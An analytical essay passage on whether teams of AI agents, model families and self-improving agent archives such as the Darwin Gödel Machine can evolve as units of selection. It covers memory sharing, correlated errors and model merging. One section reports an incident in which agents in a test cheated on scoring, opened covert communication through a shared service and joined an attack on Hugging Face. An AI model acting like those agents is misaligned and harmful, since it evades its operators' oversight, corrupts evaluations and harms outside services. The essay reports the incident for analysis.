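Notes make teams differ most clearly if every member of a team can read them and no other team can. If each agent keeps its own notes, much of the variation lies within teams. *CoMem* (2026) proposes giving each agent a private memory and access to a shared pool of selected lessons. If each team had its own pool, the pools could differ between teams while the private memories kept some variation within each team. Fine-tuning a model on one team's work can create a similar difference in the weights, and new teams that start from the fine-tuned model inherit it.

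Separate memories may not be enough to make teams differ if they start out identical and learn nothing from outside. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or task. They represented the meaning of each passage as a vector and measured the distance between vectors, with zero meaning that they point in the same direction. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.19 from its first ten rounds, and separate conversations stayed fairly close to one another. In shorter tests, none of 13 changes reliably produced more varied conversations that still made sense, even when the researchers mixed models from different families.

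Researchers disagree about what causes agents to converge. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes it mainly to how agents are connected, and reports that larger groups and denser communication make it worse. But Kong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a single model responded to its own output, so communication between agents can't be the whole explanation. Teams at work also have different customers and problems, which these closed conversations lacked.

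Even without outside information, small differences can grow if agents copy successful peers. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied populations of 12 agents that all used the same model. In each round of a game, one agent in every pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations of each model for ten generations.

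Donations tended to rise in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fall in populations of GPT-4o, while cooperation in several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations grew and then collapsed. Populations of the same model also diverged. Three of the five Claude populations became cooperative, after starting with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%. The two that did not had started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if a population starts out generous enough, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

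Allowing agents to spend their own resources to reduce another agent's also affected models differently. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, and their populations became much poorer. Claude agents almost never did it, and their populations became somewhat richer on average.

This experiment shows that the populations diverged, but it is less clear why. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the changes might come from a bias in how each model rewrites strategies, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that results in such games follow largely from the payoffs the experimenters choose. That is a good reason not to generalise to other settings, but it can't explain why populations with identical payoffs diverged.

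The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still differ when given the same instructions. Willis and colleagues also tested the collective strategies from their three models against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, the strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini contributed 68% and 67% of the time on average, compared with 39% for those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

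How the operator founds new teams determines whether differences between teams last. A team founded from one existing team can inherit that team's mix of members, prompts and notes. If the operator instead draws ten members for each new team at random from all the teams, the variance between new teams is on average a tenth of the variance among agents, as with groups of cells that have ten founders.

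Founding every new team from the same winning team would also erase the differences between teams. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each token, the leading lineage made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when they replaced agents at random. If the same thing happened to teams, selection between them would have few differences to act on until new ones arose. An operator can avoid this by founding new teams from several successful teams and keeping their lines of descent separate.

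### How quickly sharing erases differences

Suppose four teams spend different shares of their time checking their work, and in each round every team moves a fraction m of the way towards the average. A team that starts a distance d from the average is then (1 − m) × d away from it. Variance depends on squared distances, so each round multiplies the variance between teams by

(1 − m)²

With m at 0.5, the differences shrink as follows.

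| | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Variance between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 24% | 40% | 56% | 320 |
| After one round | 20% | 28% | 36% | 44% | 80 |
| After two rounds | 26% | 30% | 34% | 38% | 20 |
| After three rounds | 29% | 31% | 33% | 35% | 5 |

The average stays at 32%, but the variance falls to 1/64 of its original value in three rounds. If m were 0.1, the same drop would take 20 rounds.

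Teams may also develop new differences between rounds. If their separate work adds a variance of v after each round of sharing, and the new differences are unrelated to the old ones, the total settles at

v ÷ (1 − (1 − m)²)

If v is 20, the variance settles at about 27 when m is 0.5 and about 105 when m is 0.1. Regular sharing therefore limits how much teams can differ, but it doesn't have to make them identical.

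One way to mix teams is to reassign their members. If every team of ten exchanges one randomly chosen member each round, and all members affect the team's trait equally, m averages about 0.1. This assumes that agents keep their notes and prompts when they move. If the operator has wiped an agent's memory, moving it might change nothing.

### Shared skills and central updates

In agent software, a skill is a written procedure for a type of task. In *SkillClaw* (2026), by Ma, Yang and colleagues, an AI agent revises a shared library of skills every night, using records of all the users' sessions. The system tests each revision against the current version and sends the better one to every user's agent. The agents therefore start each day with the same skills, even if they worked differently the day before. *FederatedSkill* (2026) describes a server that merges similar skills from different users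 into one.

Both systems erase differences for a good reason, since a lesson one user's agent learns can help everyone else's. Selection can still act on the skills, as it can on an approved set of notes, but teams that share the library won't differ in the skills they get from it.

A company that trains one model on the pooled work of all its teams and gives it to every team effectively sets m to 1 for differences in the weights, but leaves m at 0 for differences in the notes. Suppose the variance of 320 consisted of 200 from the weights and an unrelated 120 from the notes. A central model update would remove the 200 and leave the 120, provided that the new model responded to the notes as the old ones did. The results from Kang and colleagues make that condition doubtful in some cases. The notes could remain unchanged after the update but stop affecting behaviour, or affect it more than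 before.

### Merging models

Merging the weights of all the teams' models also makes the teams alike if they all adopt the merged model. They may also lose abilities. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) reports large and uneven losses of specialist ability after merging, and *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (Skorobogat, Roth et al., 2025) describes diminishing returns as developers merge more specialists.

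In experiments in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), only merged models were competent at every type of task. How often two parent models confidently disagreed when asked the same questions before merging partly predicted how much accuracy the merger would lose. Comparing the parents' weights was much less informative.

Merging can also create differences, as sex does, if developers combine different parent models and keep the offspring separate. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes eight merged models with different strengths, including one that answered chemistry questions none of the others could. The effect of merging therefore depends on whether every team receives the same merged model.

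### How alike are different models?

An operator might try to keep teams different by buying their models from different suppliers. This helps less than the suppliers' names suggest.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

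Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request will share a subject and some vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, they found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original answers still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. In their own test, 15 models produced 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% compared it to a river. The similarity is real, but its size is uncertain because neither study compared the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so an operator may be able to increase diversity without retraining the models.

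If teams are supposed to check one another, it matters more whether they make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, so an operator who uses better models may get less diversity.

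Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, since a tempting wrong answer would also mislead many people with no shared training history. Whatever the cause, an operator who relies on several teams to catch errors is less likely to catch the ones they share.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much this redundancy costs. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth roughly

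N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

For models from different companies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures exaggerate how alike the models are, because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since the outcomes were the same for both. More encouragingly, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a software experiment in which majority voting among three agent-written versions of a program reduced average failures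 from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

### When separation fails

Differences between teams also depend on keeping the teams separate, which can be hard. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a cybersecurity test where each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Two staff members from the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a service they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging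 Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The attack grew out of a joint effort to learn how the test was scored. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

Agents that started later read the earlier agents' messages and joined their projects. One early agent passed its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. The messages had become a shared memory that OpenAI never intended to provide, so what one agent learned could outlast its run and influence agents launched days later.

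METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and a small part of the communication was missing, so the exact counts are less certain than the general picture. The agents were meant to be separate individuals, not rival teams, but a similar leak between teams would mix their knowledge while the operator believed that m was zero, and would make their results misleading as independent tests. To know how separate its teams are, a company has to check both which memories it has deliberately connected and which shared services can carry messages.

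### Keeping teams different without selecting among them

Suppose three teams check every payment and each misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, one fraud in 1,000 gets past all three. If they always make the same mistakes, one in ten does, and the company gains nothing from the second and third teams.

The company also needs a good way to use the differences. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed tended to choose the same wrong answer and could outvote the ones that were right. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simplified case, that the most accurate models would always make the best group if their errors were independent. Because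 errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition.

Too little sharing is also a problem, since teams that never learn from one another repeat the same mistakes. Cuadros and colleagues recommend keeping notes about an agent's own role private and sharing a lesson more widely only after someone has reviewed the evidence for it. They illustrate this with records from one running system, where an unreviewed memory file kept three false entries until an audit. They have not compared the system with alternatives, so it isn't clear how much the review improves results.

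Selection can also act on the differences that protect the company. If one team clears payments faster because it skips a check, and the company starts new teams from whichever team clears the most, the omission will spread. The company would also lose the differences that let other teams catch the frauds this one missed.

Differences between teams lead to selection only if some teams leave more successors than others because of what they inherit. A company could keep three different teams and always replace each with one successor built from its own prompts and notes. The teams would stay different, and none could spread by displacing the others. The company could also choose at random which teams to copy, although chance would then gradually reduce the number of lineages. Neither policy lets the company deliberately make more copies of its best team, so it might use these policies only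 for teams whose main job is to check the others.

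## Does any present AI collective qualify as an individual of this kind?

No present AI system qualifies in the strict sense, because Clarke's 2016 definition covers only collections of living parts. If we drop that restriction, we can still ask whether any group of agents or models can undergo selection against rival groups, and whether anything limits selection among its parts. None of these four cases clearly qualifies as a collective: a swarm of subagents that a coordinator starts for one job, a lasting team with its own memory, a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and the archive of agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The single agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, are units of selection.

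### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a "Gödel machine", an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The program's prompts, tools and working methods can all change, while the model stays fixed. The system repeats four steps.

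1. **Choice of parent.** A fixed program draws an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. **Self-modification.** The parent examines its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. **Benchmark test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows basic competence, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents may go on to a larger set.
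4. **Archive.** An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive permanently. The system discards the rest.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has three offspring has a weight of 10, while one that scores 20% and has none has a weight of 20, so the system is twice as likely to choose the weaker agent. This deliberately loosens the link between ability and number of offspring, which keeps unusual lineages going. It seems to have helped, since the best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance.

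After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress was worse when only the original agent wrote the changes, or when the system kept only the latest working agent. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's code solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original agent's code solved 19.0%, so the improvement was in the code, which offspring inherit.

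In this first version, the researchers wrote the procedure for choosing what agents should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of each agent's editable code. They then tried tasks outside programming, such as predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. On that task, the new version reached a median accuracy of 71% over five runs, while the original scored zero. But the starting agent also scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. A version of the original that the researchers adapted by hand reached 59%, and the difference between it and the new version was not statistically significant.

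Some of these later agents also began keeping notes. In one note, an agent compared the 55th and 64th agents and proposed combining their strengths. An agent can therefore learn from agents that are not its ancestors, which makes its parentage slightly less clear.

### A single agent or a group?

The unit of selection in the original Darwin Gödel Machine is the single agent. The system tests agents one at a time, and each new agent has one parent. Some agents evolved to make several attempts at a task and have a second model choose the best. But an agent's offspring inherit its code, not the winning attempt, so selection among attempts doesn't accumulate.

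*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that treats a group of agents as the "fundamental evolutionary unit". In each round, a program ranks all the agents in the archive by their individual scores, with a bonus for solving an unusual mix of tasks, and selects the top two. These two pool the records of their changes and failures, and each produces one new agent. The method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced the same number of agents. Its best agent drew on 17 ancestors, compared with nine for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

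This method does not make pairs of agents units of selection, though *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes it as moving the unit from individuals to groups. The two new agents enter the archive separately and may never work together again, so pairs don't have offspring pairs. Pooling records mixes what single agents inherit, much as sex or gene exchange among bacteria does. For pairs to be units of selection, the program would have to score each pair jointly and keep its offspring together.

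Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure based on clades, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Judging an agent by its clade is a sensible way to estimate its promise, but it doesn't make the clade an individual, just as counting an aphid's descendants doesn't make her clone one insect.

A transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* comes closer to reproduction by a collective. One agent from each of five finished runs was used to start a new run on a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In effect, each old archive founded a new one through a bottleneck of one agent. In a 50-round test that held fixed the part of the agent that writes changes, the new runs reached a median accuracy of 63%. Runs that began with the original agent stayed at zero, so the transferred agents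 had carried something useful from the old archives to the new ones.

However, each old run supplied one founder, so there was no selection among runs. The comparison was also with an agent that had not evolved, so it can't show whether the new runs inherited the differences among the five old ones. When all parts of the agents could change and the runs lasted 200 rounds, the advantage shrank to 64% against 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

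### The four cases compared

None of these papers applies Godfrey-Smith's scores to its system, so the placements in the next two tables are judgments based on how the systems work. The numbers are scores of 0, ½ or 1 for bottleneck, reproductive specialisation and integration.

| | Temporary swarm | Lasting team | Open-weight family | Darwin Gödel Machine archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reproduces | Nothing; every swarm starts from the same template | Nothing, unless the operator copies the team | Single models | Single agents |
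| Who does the copying | The coordinator starts subagents, and the operator starts coordinators | The operator | Outside developers | The parent writes the new code, but a fixed program picks the parent |
| Bottleneck | 1: one coordinator | 0: all members and notes | 1: one base model | 1: one starting agent |
| Germ line | 1: only the coordinator can start agents | 0 | 0: anyone can adapt any member | 0: any agent may become a parent |
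| Integration | ½: shared job, central control | ½: shared memory and roles | 0: members work separately | 0: members work separately |
| Do rival collectives differ heritably? | No | Yes, if copied notes and roles affect results | Families differ, but don't found families as wholes | Runs differ, but normally found no new runs |
| Verdict | Not an individual | Marginal if the operator copies successful teams, otherwise not | Not an individual, though single models may be units of selection | Not an individual, though its agents are units of selection |

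The three scores on their own give a misleading ranking, with the swarm level with *Volvox* and the lasting team level with a sponge. Suppose a company launches 50 swarms from one prompt and deletes them all after an hour. The best swarm has nothing to pass on that the worst one lacks, so copying its template changes nothing. The swarm has the form of a well-organised life cycle, but successive swarms are related more like cars from one factory than like parents and offspring.

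The lasting team has the opposite profile. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) defines a collective as its agents plus the structure of roles, communication and division of labour that connects them. Each agent consists of a model and its prompts, memory and tools. If the operator copies all of this, the new team can resemble the old one very closely without any bottleneck. An animal can't copy its whole body cell by cell in this way. But the missing bottleneck matters for policing, because notes that compete inside the old team will keep competing inside the new one, like the mixed cells in a bud of *Hydra*.

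A family of open-weight models grows without reproducing. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then more slowly again. Any adapted model that has offspring heads a smaller family inside the larger one, so, as with Pando, there is no particular moment when one family becomes two.

### What the operator supplies

All four cases depend on outside machinery, as viruses do, but they differ in how much the collective maintains for itself.

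| Case | What people supply | What the collective maintains | Single change that would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary swarm | Template, computers, the job | Its division of work, for as long as it runs | Start new coordinators with notes from the most successful earlier ones |
| Lasting team | Computers, copying, separation from other teams | Its memory and working habits | Found new teams by copying the most successful whole teams |
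| Open-weight family | Training, hosting, choice of parent | Nothing as a family | Regularly merge each family's models into one founder of a new family |
| Darwin Gödel Machine archive | Frozen model, tests, rule for choosing parents | The agents' ability to rewrite themselves | Start more new archives from agents in the most successful old ones |

The lasting team needs the easiest change, because its operator already has the files and a reason to copy a team that does well. Merging can destroy the specialist abilities that made the model family distinctive, so the change for that family is the least likely to be enough.

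The Darwin Gödel Machine also came up in the dispute over feral AI. Boudry reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see techniques like this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. He replies that people chose the benchmarks, and that success on them largely decides which agents reproduce. He is right that people control selection, but the agents write their own variations, and in *Hyperagents* they can also rewrite the procedure that produces those variations. In their main experiments, the researchers kept the tests and the choice of parents fixed, partly for safety. They made only preliminary attempts to let the system improve how it chooses parents. If developers let it do so, people would still set the tests but would have less say over which agents reproduce.

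### Could a person and an AI be one individual?

The collective might also include people, as Rainey (2023) proposes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. People reproduce and AI devices don't, so he imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Pairs of person and device would then differ, leave offspring pairs and pass on their joint traits. The law would be a scaffold, but Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make each partner depend on the other until they no longer needed the law.

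Rainey illustrates the first step with bacteria. His colleagues grew mixtures of red and green cells in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 wells and started two new ones from each. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both colours survived. Selection on partnerships can therefore outweigh one partner's advantage within them. The experiment doesn't show that the partners came to depend on each other; Rainey infers that from a mathematical model.

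One objection is that the same argument would apply to hammers. Parents can leave a hammer to a child, and a good hammer may affect how well the child does. Rainey answers that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect a closer partnership, but it doesn't separate the cases in principle, because a family hammer that each generation reshaped would also meet the condition, if only weakly.

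Rainey doubts that whole societies could become individuals, because, unlike beehives, they don't leave offspring that resemble them. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* similarly argues that human cultural evolution may include major transitions, but not transitions in individuality.

In their 2025 article, Rainey and Hochberg considered a much larger composite, made up of humans and AI. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening, which describes a global AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises a possible division of labour in which people would provide reproduction and energy, and the AI would be the hub for information. However, one global system has no rivals, and if everybody is attached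 to the same AI, it gives no family a heritable advantage over another.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) largely accepts this point. It distinguishes three routes and requires the composite itself to reproduce and pass on its traits.

- On the first route, AI systems persist without reproducing but change which people do well. This alters human evolution without creating a new individual.
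- On the second, AI systems have their own lineages and form lasting partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells.
- On the third, children inherit AI from their parents as a regular part of their development. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

Present systems mostly fit the first route. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have lineages, as the second route requires, but no human child inherits a partnership with one of them. Parents sometimes hand down phones with their apps and data, which is a small step along the third route. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, stresses that it explains how to recognise a transition and doesn't predict one.

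The third route also faces a problem of timing. Lo and Zhao estimate that one human generation now spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Suppose each AI generation preserves 90% of whatever makes one family's AI different from another's. After 25 generations, only about 7% of the original difference is left:

0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

A family could keep adding new differences through use, but a child would inherit little of what had distinguished the grandparents' AI. A reliable way to copy the parents' AI to the child and preserve its distinctive traits through later updates would therefore help more than any other single change.

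If such a composite of people and AI did evolve, people might not be in charge of it. Rainey points out that the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Selection on the composite would favour whichever arrangement left more successors, even if the AI made the decisions and people kept it running.
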